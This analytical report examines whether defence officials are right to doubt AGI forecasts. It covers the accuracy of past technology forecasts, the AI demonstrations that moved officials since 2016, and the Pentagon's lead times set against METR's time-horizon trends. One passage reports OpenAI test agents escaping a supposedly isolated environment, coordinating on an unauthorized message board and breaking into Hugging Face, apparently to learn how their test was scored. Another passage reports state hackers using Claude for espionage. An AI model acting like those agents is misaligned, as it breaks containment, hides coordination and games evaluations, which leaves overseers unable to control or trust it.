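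Both Tauri Group studies report that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. In Mullins's data, however, this comparison covers only the 236 of 423 events that eventually happened. It leaves out predicted events that haven't happened, such as the building of a Moon base, because they have no date to compare with the forecast. If those forecasts were counted as too early, the overall record would lean toward optimism.

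In the scorings, forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about tanks and guns. In Kott and Perconti's sample, forecasts about sensors, networks and cyber operations averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were good, compared with half or fewer in every other field. He thought the steady improvement in computers, already visible in 1967, had made them easier to forecast. Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who had projected past trends forward from 1966 would have overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics.

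AI forecasts have lacked the accuracy of computing forecasts. RAND's panels expected a machine that could pass IQ tests, and they expected automatic translators by 1984, decades before machine translation was good enough for everyday use. In 2022, forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Because the errors have been large in both directions, officials cannot correct AI forecasts simply by adding or subtracting a few years.

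Sudden changes are the hardest to foresee. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), researchers studying long-range political forecasts chose slow-moving subjects, such as changes in national borders, to give forecasters a "sporting chance". Fission and the hydrogen bomb upset earlier forecasts because within a few years they changed what was possible.

The scorings provide almost no evidence of how often forecasters miss such changes, because graders start from a list of predictions. They can count false alarms but not the important technologies that nobody put on the list. A ministry that correctly predicted ten modest improvements but overlooked the atomic bomb would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti consider this inability to count missed technologies perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

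### Does predicting no change work better?

The little evidence available doesn't show that doubt is safer than bold prediction. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Technical experts did little better than other people. These results cover all kinds of predictions, and people may predict no change mainly where change already seems possible.

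A few of the forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed were also doubts, all from the defense scholar Michael O'Hanlon. He was right that tanks would be no lighter in 2020 and that armies would not have electromagnetic guns on vehicles or aircraft. But he also expected that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield, whereas soldiers in Ukraine now routinely share drone video. This was his one clear error, and it concerned information technology, which was improving steadily.

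### What a date for AGI is worth

An official who predicts AGI for 2050 is making a 24-year forecast, which would succeed under the 30% rule if AGI arrived between about 2043 and 2057. Only 37% of the long-range technology forecasts in Mullins's sample passed that test, so AGI would more likely than not arrive earlier, later or never. A company head who predicts AGI for 2030 has a margin of little more than a year on either side. Kott and Perconti report that forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time in the earlier Tauri Group work, so that prediction will probably miss too. These rates come from other technologies and are only a starting point, but they give no reason to treat the 2050 date as more reliable than the 2030 one.

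The basis of a forecast matters more than how soon its date is. Many people who expect AGI soon rely on trends in AI's test scores, and evaluations of past forecasts found that those based on such trends were modestly more accurate about timing. But a trend can predict only what it measures, so extrapolating mathematics scores doesn't show when AI will learn on the job as people do.

Officials who expect AGI to take decades have a stronger case if they name the obstacle, as Bush could have done with the weight of the bomb. If they doubt AGI because current models cannot form lasting memories, they can watch for progress on memory and change their forecast when it comes. Without a named obstacle, they have nothing to watch for, and past official forecasts have not been accurate enough for others to take this one on trust.

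## AI demonstrations that changed security officials' minds

Officials who distrust forecasts may still believe a result they can see. Since 2016, several AI results and incidents have drawn quick reactions from generals, cabinet members and presidents. If their doubt comes from careful judgment, the strongest evidence should have moved them most, but if it comes from how their institutions work, their reactions should have depended more on whether a result affected an existing institutional priority. Officials can use a speech after an event to announce a plan they already had, so dates are often better evidence of cause than their statements.

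### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many people have described the plan as a reaction to the matches.

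The matches interested Chinese officers. Kania (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that the Chinese military usually learns from other countries' wars, but that its thinking about AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game". The military held high-level seminars on the result. Several months after Lee's defeat, a command body of China's Central Military Commission wrote that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command, according to CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

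The link to the national plan is weaker. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* relies on two unnamed professors who had advised Beijing on AI and told The New York Times that the Go defeats played a role. Ke Jie's defeat cannot have started the plan, because an expert committee was already discussing a strategy for 2030 on 1 September 2016, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). Lee's defeat, less than six months before that discussion, could have helped.

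Other causes also contributed. China published an industrial plan covering robots and smart manufacturing in May 2015. Its three-year plan for AI came out in May 2016, only two months after Lee's match, so officials had probably begun writing it before the match. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) adds that Chinese military researchers were closely following the Pentagon's AI plans. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains the 2030 plan without AlphaGo, pointing to China's tradition of central planning and a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. AlphaGo probably helped the plan's supporters make their case, but China would quite likely have had an AI plan without it.

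Chinese officers read too much into the game. One commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But unlike in war, both Go players can see the whole board and the rules never change. Kania noticed "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" about AI in the Chinese military, though some of its writers warned that AI was not "all powerful".

AlphaGo was better evidence about the pace of progress. In the spring of 2016, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work said in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy* that the Pentagon had not expected such a win for several more years. The Third Offset was his effort to use AI and autonomous machines to make up for Chinese and Russian military gains. Officials whose forecast for Go was off by years had good reason to distrust their other forecasts about AI.

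Work himself was convinced of AI's importance before AlphaGo's match. In November 2015, four months earlier, Pellerin (2015) quoted him on a Pentagon study whose members had told him "we can't prove it but we believe we are at an inflection point". He was already building his strategy around their judgment. At least one very senior official was therefore willing to act on AI before he had proof, and he later used AlphaGo to persuade others.

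### The book on Xi's shelf

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall described what persuaded the Pentagon's leaders. He recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech from his Pentagon office in 2018 and seeing *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He called it "a very clear sign to us in the leadership of the Defense Department" of what was at stake.

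The book was on Xi's bookshelf. *Xi's bookshelf illustrates goal of developing AI powerhouse* (An, 2018), an article in the state-run China Daily, identified it and a second book about AI. Beall made a trivial error in placing the speech on New Year's Day, since the annual broadcast is on 31 December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the world should pay attention to Xi Jinping's bookshelf* (2018).

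The book's effects are harder to identify. Beall was speaking seven years later, in a talk meant to persuade his audience to act, and he didn't name a decision that followed from the book. The Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, and the speech may have helped the center's supporters. But Work had started the Pentagon's best-known AI project eight months before the broadcast.

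The book on Xi's shelf was very weak evidence of China's ambitions in AI. China had published its AI plan, with targets and a timetable, five months earlier. Displaying a book requires no commitment, and Xi may have wanted foreigners to notice it, since state media pointed it out. If the book influenced Pentagon leaders more than the plan had, they were responding to a vivid image of a rival's ambition.

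Each country was also reacting to the other. Chinese officers had studied Work's strategy, and China's plan then alarmed Americans, including Work. In November 2017, after he had left office, he heard Eric Schmidt call for an American AI strategy to match China's. Work told Clark (2017), in *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*, that it made him think of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev saying "We will bury you". Each side could cite the other's interest as proof that AI would matter in war, although that interest did not show what AI could do.

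### Maven, the Pentagon's own demonstration

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in a memo of 26 April 2017. Its official purpose was to help analysts who could not keep up with the video from American drones. The Department of Defense said the project would first focus on recognizing 38 kinds of objects, especially in the war against the Islamic State.

Worry about China also motivated the project. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, says officials had been looking for an AI project that would help them catch up with what a war against China would demand. They chose video because it was a narrow task where they could show that the idea worked. In one case she describes, five people watched a drone's video all day and still missed a great deal.

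Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Maven, gave both reasons at the time. In OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan Part 1* (2018), recorded in November 2017, he complained of too much video and warned that China was investing billions in AI. He was skeptical about AGI even while running the Pentagon's most urgent AI program. "Broad AI, however, is so far away," he said, and he gave no thought to the kind of AI that Elon Musk talked about.

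By September 2026, Shanahan's emphasis had changed. In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, he and Philip Reiner said they took it as given that AI could become extraordinarily powerful. They thought national security practitioners had "largely gotten right" their assessment of its risks, but that this had not been enough to move their institutions. Shanahan did not give a date for AGI. Still, he is one of the few senior officers whose public views on advanced AI can be compared across nine years, and his views moved in the same direction as the evidence.

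Work's wider effort met resistance inside the Pentagon. RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* reports that the armed services feared new technology would leave them with fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. One participant recalled that about a third of the officials in a key working group believed in the strategy, a third had been ordered to attend, and a third were skeptics who wanted to learn more. The Islamic State's drones were cheap and crude, but General Paul Selva, then the country's second-ranking officer, said their use had made a real impression on people.

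Some reformers won support by starting small. Raj Shah, who ran the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, told RAND that officials would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal out of hand. He chose modest projects that could "put some wins on the board," such as a $1.5 million contract for small drones that map a room before commandos enter it.

Maven grew in a similar way. Military intelligence users praised its first tools, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, faced resistance for its first five years. The software had its first large operational test in 2022, when American officers used it to find Russian tanks in Ukraine. It did poorly with tanks and snow at first, so engineers retrained it overnight.

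An official at the agency that analyzes satellite images later told Manson that image recognition had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures don't show whether the targets were the right ones. Maven probably spread because officers could see it doing part of their existing job faster.

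### A dogfight with a planned sequel

In August 2020, a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organized by DARPA. Three weeks later, Defense Secretary Mark Esper praised the "tectonic impact of machine learning" on war and announced a contest between full-sized aircraft in 2024 (*A Fighter Pilot Will Dogfight an AI-Controlled Jet in 2024, Esper Says*, 2020). Breaking Defense described his speech as a challenge to China and Russia.

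DARPA had planned the flights before the pilot's defeat, although Esper seemed to be reacting to it. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's event notice, *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round*, already described a program that would move from simulation to small aircraft and then to full-sized ones. Janes (2020) likewise called the live dogfights a continuation of that program. The result gave Esper a good story for his speech and may have protected the program's budget, but there is little evidence that it changed the plan.

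The simulation also favored the program, which always had its opponent's exact position, information no real pilot has. It won partly with head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. The result showed that AI could fly very precisely at close range. Flight tests were the right way to find out how much of that skill would carry over to a real aircraft. In September 2023, ahead of Esper's date, an AI-controlled F-16 flew practice dogfights against a crewed one.

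In May 2024 Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the Air Force, rode in the AI-controlled jet for about an hour. He said afterward he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to fire weapons in war. A single flight cannot show how often a system would fire at the wrong aircraft, so Kendall, like the officers who watched AlphaGo, concluded more than the demonstration supported.

### ChatGPT and Task Force Lima

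OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima to find out where the Pentagon could use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and what could go wrong. The causal link is strong, because language models had existed for years but the Pentagon set up a task force on them only after ChatGPT made them famous.

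By November 2023, according to Hicks, the department had found more than 180 possible uses, such as debugging software and summarizing documents. She also said most commercial models were not yet mature enough to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Space Force had temporarily barred its members from using such tools on the web because of worries about data security. In December 2024 the Pentagon closed the task force and set up a unit with $100 million to test the technology.

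Officials looked for uses, listed the dangers and then paid for trials, which was close to what careful judgment would recommend for a promising but unreliable tool. But the task force mostly asked what the models of 2023 could do for existing offices, the habit that Danzig's interviewer, Teddy Collins, had complained about. A list of 180 uses gave Pentagon leaders little idea of how quickly the models were improving, which mattered most for AGI.

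### DeepSeek and a misread price

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests and that anyone could download. A week later, Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Navy had already told its personnel not to use it, and the Pentagon soon began blocking it on parts of its network.

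Much of the alarm came from the belief that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. That figure came from a paper about V3, the earlier model on which R1 was based. DeepSeek had multiplied the 2.788 million hours of chip time it used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the paper that this left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, and the company's actual spending on chips was far higher. People misleadingly compared this partial cost of developing one model with the entire budgets of American companies.

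The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report had been public since late December 2024, but most officials and investors paid attention to it only a month later, after R1 became popular and share prices fell.

In his talk that May, Beall said China's breakthroughs had "erased our lead" and that DeepSeek's models matched American abilities from a few months before at a tenth of the cost. By that account, DeepSeek was still a few months behind, so the lead had not been erased. A like-for-like comparison would also have shown a smaller saving than the headlines did, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that training one of his company's leading 2024 models cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei had a reason to play down a competitor, but DeepSeek's own paper supports his main point.

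R1 should still have changed some officials' estimates of China's position. China was not years behind, and American limits on chip exports had not kept a Chinese company from building an excellent model. R1 was weaker evidence about how soon anyone would build AGI, because American models could already do most of what it did.

### Spies, Mythos and Hugging Face

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The company said AI did 80% to 90% of the work and the hackers broke into a few of their targets. Within two weeks the House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify.

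The committee was clearly responding to the report, but outsiders had trouble judging how much the report proved. Anthropic published few technical details that other experts could check, and it sells AI for cyber defense. However, it admitted that the hackers had used its own product, Claude, and that Claude had sometimes invented results, which limited how much of the work the hackers could automate. A fair reader would have concluded that AI was already making espionage cheaper, but been unsure by how much.

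The next demonstration, in April 2026, was harder to doubt. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organizations so they could repair their systems first. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the leaders of large American banks to warn them about the model.

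Officials had better evidence this time. Software makers could examine the flaws and fix them, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos independently. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

Emil Michael kept the Pentagon's recent ban on Anthropic in place but treated the company's Mythos model as a separate national security problem, because the government had to secure its networks against models of that kind. He took AI much more seriously as a threat to computer networks he was responsible for than as a general danger, and in September he dismissed Jacob Coxon's warning about human extinction.

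In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents caused the most unusual of these incidents. The company was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it thought was an isolated environment, and they broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

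The break-in is directly relevant to whether people can keep control of advanced AI, because no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and no foreign government was involved. It is limited evidence, since OpenAI had put the agents to work on hacking, and agents doing office work might never try anything similar. But it was still far more relevant to the dangers of AGI than a game of Go was to command in war.

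The clearest official response came from California, which sued OpenAI in November for failing to take adequate precautions. The Pentagon has shown little public sign of changing any plan because of the break-in, though it may have done so in secret.

### What moved officials and what did not

| Demonstration | An early official response | Delay | Evidence of a causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | China drafts an AI strategy for 2030 | Under 6 months | Moderate, with several other causes |
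| AlphaDogfight | Esper announces flight tests | 3 weeks | Weak, since DARPA had already planned them |
| ChatGPT | Task Force Lima | 8 months | Strong |
| DeepSeek's R1 | The Navy tells personnel not to use it | 4 days | Strong |
| AI-run espionage | A House committee asks Amodei to testify | 2 weeks | Strong |
| Claude Mythos | Bessent and Powell warn the banks | Same week | Strong |
| Hugging Face break-in | California sues OpenAI | Nearly 4 months | Strong, but not a security institution |

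The fastest responses were a ban, a meeting and a request for testimony, all of which took little effort and are easy to reverse. They show that officials were paying attention, but not that they had changed their beliefs about where AI was heading.

Officials have reacted much less to steady progress than to these single events, even where the steady progress was better evidence. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best models could do fewer than one in ten of its apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. Anyone following those results had reason to expect something like Mythos, but no cabinet member seems to have called in the banks over them. Some officials were following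 them, since the British government funds the institute.

In 2026, a general-purpose model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is much stronger evidence of broad reasoning ability than AlphaGo, which could only play Go. AlphaGo led to seminars at the top of the Chinese military. The proof has had no comparable visible effect on American defense officials, though only a few weeks have passed.

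Whether a rival was involved explains more of this pattern than how strong the evidence was. Americans noticed Xi's bookshelf and DeepSeek's price because both were Chinese, and Chinese officers studied AlphaGo partly because they were already watching American plans. The exceptions are ChatGPT, which officials could try, and Mythos, which threatened systems they had to protect. Maven also won over skeptics by being useful, although it took years.

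Embarrassment seems to matter less. Chinese censors banned live broadcasts of Ke Jie's match, possibly out of wounded pride, but Kania thought the reason might have been the government's poor relations with Google. DeepSeek embarrassed Americans who had boasted of a long lead, but it was also a Chinese success, so embarrassment can't be separated from concern about a rival. The Hugging Face break-in mainly embarrassed OpenAI, and the Pentagon had no need to defend itself.

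This list leaves out most of the demonstrations that officials ignored, so it probably makes them look more responsive than they are. It still refutes the strongest version of the institutional explanation, in which defense officials keep their doubts whatever happens. Officials have changed their minds about AI several times since 2016, and Work changed his before he had proof.

But officials judging carefully would have given less weight to a bookshelf and more to graphs of steady progress. They reacted most when a rival had AI, or when AI helped with work they already did or threatened a system they already guarded. This pattern favors a milder version of the institutional explanation, in which an institution's existing concerns determine which evidence its members notice. The Pentagon's silence about AGI also fits this explanation.

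In 2017, officials could reasonably argue that AI demonstrations gave them no reason to change their minds about AGI, because AlphaGo could play only Go and Maven could only label objects in video. That argument is weaker in December 2026, even if none of these events demonstrated AGI, because general-purpose models produced Mythos's discoveries, the Hugging Face break-in and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within eight months.

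## Does waiting for proof make a defense institution late?

A defense ministry is late if its preparations take longer than its warning time, which runs from when the evidence convinces officials to the event they need to be ready for. Officials have reacted to some AI results within days, but a ministry that reacts quickly can still be late. Waiting for proof shortens the warning time. Whether that does any harm depends on how long the preparations take. The Pentagon can buy a chatbot in months, but it needs years to train specialists or build a submarine.

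### How long the Pentagon takes

Major weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). GAO expects the average to rise because several programs have delayed important steps or have not yet set new delivery dates.

The Pentagon also has faster ways to buy technology. Its "middle tier" is for prototypes and equipment that it can finish within five years, although GAO has found programs on this route that ended without producing anything troops could use. Since March 2025 the department has preferred a separate route for software, which lets programs write shorter requirements and improve a product in small steps.

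Every way of getting new money takes time. If an official becomes convinced about AGI in December 2026, the first budget they can fully shape is the one for fiscal year 2029, and its money will not arrive for at least 22 months.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR rates software tasks by how long they take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however fast the model works. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) put the doubling time at four months, close to METR's 131-day estimate.

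Dividing a lead time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that pass before the response is ready.

| Response | Lead time | Doublings at 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a commercial model, if that takes three months | 3 months | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Getting new money through the 2029 budget | 22 months | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Completing a middle-tier program on time | 5 years | 9.3 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
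| Completing an average major weapon program | 12 years | 22.4 | 33.5 | 49.2 |

While an official waited for the 2029 budget, the tasks AI can handle would become about 11 times longer at the slowest rate and 34 times longer at the middle one. The bottom row shows that nobody can specify in 2026 what kind of AI a weapon delivered in 2038 will face. It is useless as a forecast, because at the middle rate it implies that AI in 2038 will complete single tasks that would take a person tens of millions of years, and no trend continues that far.

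Suppose officials want to be ready for AI that can complete a year-long software project half the time, and will accept a model that completes month-long projects as proof that such AI is coming. Project length has to double 3.6 times to go from one month to twelve, which gives them 23 months of warning at the slowest rate, 15 at the middle rate and 10 at the fastest. If they need 22 months to get money and another 14 to hire people and test equipment, they will be at least a year late at any of these rates.

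To be on time with a three-year lead time, they would have to decide much earlier:

horizon when officials must decide = horizon they fear ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, they would have to decide once AI could complete tasks of about 41 hours at the slowest rate, 6 hours at the middle rate or 24 minutes at the fastest. METR's January estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was a little over five hours. So at the middle rate, the time to decide was around the start of 2026, when the best public evidence was a model that could do most of a day's programming.

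It is harder to say whether the 41-hour mark has passed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using. Officials who insist on a precise measurement may therefore have none when they need to decide.

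The argument that waiting makes an institution late is weaker when the lead time is shorter. If officials can buy and install what they need in six months with money they already have, they can wait for month-long projects and still have at least four months to spare.

### Whether the measure is right

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could make each horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, which at the middle rate would shift the date of any milestone by about five months.

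A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are neater than real work. Most are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's.

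A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If AI performance on real work were five doublings behind performance on the tests but improving at the same speed, officials would gain 22 months at the middle rate, about as long as they have to wait for the 2029 budget. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, officials have considerably more time than the table suggests, though four months of data from one company is not much to plan on.

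Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this easier range after 2023, which may have made recent doubling times look too short. But progress didn't obviously slow afterward. METR estimates that the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of just under four months.

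AI's weakness in judgment matters more for war. In November METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff thought none of the designs were useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning a military campaign probably has more in common with these tasks than with fixing a program, so the table is a better guide to how well AI can carry out cyberattacks than to how well it can command.

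Forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. A ministry that adopted the January forecast and reviewed its assumptions once a year would have relied on an outdated estimate for about ten months.

### The case that the Pentagon is already behind

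Richard Danzig's complaint that officials use AGI as an excuse for waiting is part of his broader criticism of delay. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), he warns that officials urgently need to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. In his ChinaTalk interview, he said they also let immediate needs, such as munitions for Ukraine, crowd out investment in technology. He said AI requires action "month-to-month or year-to-year".

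Danzig is especially worried about staffing. Cyber Command, which runs the military's computer network operations, gets many of its civilians from the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency. They stay two or three years, then return to the NSA, which trains and promotes them for intelligence work. Military staff also rotate through and go back to their main careers. Danzig contrasts this with Special Operations Command, which he says succeeded because the armed services had already developed and promoted specialists for it. An emergency budget couldn't produce such specialists quickly.

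Danzig spoke before the Pentagon signed its 2026 contracts with AI companies, which partly address his complaint that it was too distant from them. The contracts do less to fix its lack of expertise, as the vacancies in its office for responsible AI suggest. His account is one insider's opinion, and he doesn't measure how much sooner a better-run department would have acted.

A paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, makes a broader criticism. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the United States planned its funded defense programs over decades when almost nobody foresaw broadly capable AI. It describes defense planning as depending on two clocks, one for how fast the country develops its own weapons and one for how fast the science available to its enemies advances. The first Columbia-class submarine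 was planned on the assumption that the two would keep roughly the same pace. Its construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

Their evidence that AI can bring advances decades earlier than past trends would suggest comes from science. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins in a regular competition rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein program. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a speedup that faster chips alone would not have delivered until 2045.

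Generous and colleagues chose these cases after AI had succeeded in them. An analyst in 2015 who believed every bold claim about AI would also have expected driverless cars nearly everywhere by 2020. The examples show that a planner can badly underestimate AI by extending old trends, but not how often that happens.

Their argument about cost is stronger. A team of six mathematicians might cost about a million dollars a year and produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Even if each AI idea were a million times less likely to work, AI would still be the better value, as long as checking each idea is cheap. A rival could therefore search for a flaw in a submarine's defenses far faster than the Navy could redesign the submarine.

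No one knows whether anyone will find such a flaw. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they note that a rival would keep one secret. They want the national laboratories to run AI agents on large computers to look for such flaws first. The laboratories would receive the money for this, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the search would also be a fairly cheap way to find out whether the funded program is in trouble. Generous and colleagues would keep the existing weapons and add new kinds of defense.

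### Why a late start may do little harm

Countries that invent a military technology often gain less from it than those that adopt it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains this with his adoption-capacity theory, which holds that how fast an innovation spreads and who benefits depend on how much money it takes and how much an organization has to change to use it. An expensive weapon that fits existing routines favors rich countries. One that requires new kinds of units, training and careers favors organizations that can reform themselves, which established powers often can't do. Horowitz judges that ability by how much an organization experiments, how broadly it defines its purpose and how old it is, since older organizations accumulate groups that can block change.

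Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganization, and Britain lost its early lead. Commercial AI is cheap for a government to buy but hard to integrate into its forces. On Horowitz's theory, a country that gets a model six months after its rival could still gain the advantage if its forces know how to use it.

The theory is a good answer to people who think everything depends on inventing AGI first, but it gives little reason to wait. A follower does well only if it can reorganize, and that ability takes years to build. The theory may also fail for an AGI that greatly speeds up AI research, since its inventor's lead could keep growing.

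In September 2025 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in Foreign Affairs that pursuing AGI was holding back existing AI. AllMind's *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* summarizes their case. They thought the limits of current AI made superintelligence unlikely in the near term, and wanted the United States to spread existing tools quickly through government and industry, as China does. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) draws the same contrast with China, which has concentrated on steady improvement and wide use, especially in robotics.

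AI's progress in 2026 has weakened the skeptics' forecast, but their advice doesn't depend on it. Even if superintelligence is close, a general has wasted time if he spends the year discussing it while his troops lack a working translation tool. The advice applies best to a national crash program to build AGI, which would compete for chips, engineers and money. It applies much less to a small team that tests new models, because the team's findings would also help officials decide which tools to adopt.

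GAO's audits provide another reason to wait, at least for hardware. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 middle-tier programs began with immature technologies. Nine programs that began with several immature technologies made little progress in maturing them. GAO also reports that the Army has spent eight years and three acquisition efforts on augmented-reality headgear for soldiers without getting an operational product. GAO wants programs to start with technology that already works or to develop the unproven parts separately, and the Pentagon agrees. An official who demands proof before starting a weapon program may therefore get the weapon sooner. This is compatible with the lateness argument, which is about waiting for proof that a threat has arrived rather than proof that a component works.

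Governments can move very fast when they are frightened. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years. American regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Danzig credits that speed to government incentives for companies. In 2007 the Pentagon made mine-resistant trucks its top purchasing priority, and thousands reached Iraq within about a year.

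But vaccine makers could draw on decades of research, and mine-resistant trucks were already on the market. Marines in Iraq had urgently requested the trucks in February 2005, so the Pentagon took longer to decide on them than to deliver them. The atomic bomb took three years, which is more than eight doublings at the middle rate. Crash programs are good evidence that officials can buy or finish something quickly after a shock, but only if someone has already done the groundwork.

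### What can wait and what cannot

Waiting to buy AI models usually does little harm, and sometimes it helps. Next year's model will probably be better, and a department that signs a ten-year contract for this year's will regret it. The Pentagon still needs some current models so that people can practice using them, but it can keep the contracts short and replace the models as they age.

Protecting model weights, the files that store what a model has learned, is different because theft is permanent. If a rival copies an AGI's weights, improving security afterward will not get them back. Mitre asked senators in 2025 what the government would do if a company announced a forthcoming model equal to a million top programmers "at the touch of a button". By then the weights would already exist, or nearly exist, and the company would have only the protection it had already built. But strict controls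 slow researchers down and make a model harder to share widely, which is where security really conflicts with Horowitz and Kahn's advice.

Officials can't wait for proof before hardening networks either, because an attacker who gets in before the repair may leave hidden access behind. A head start like the one Anthropic gave selected organizations with Claude Mythos helps only organizations with people ready to make the repairs. Most of this work would be worth doing just to stop ordinary hackers, so officials lose little if AGI never comes.

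Training staff is the hardest preparation to speed up. If the Pentagon wants commanders in 2036 with ten years' experience of AI, it has to start training them now. In an emergency it can borrow engineers from companies, but they will not know how the military works, and its own officers will not have learned to judge a model's answers. A few hundred career specialists would cost very little by the Pentagon's standards, so they are worth paying for even if the probability of AGI is low.

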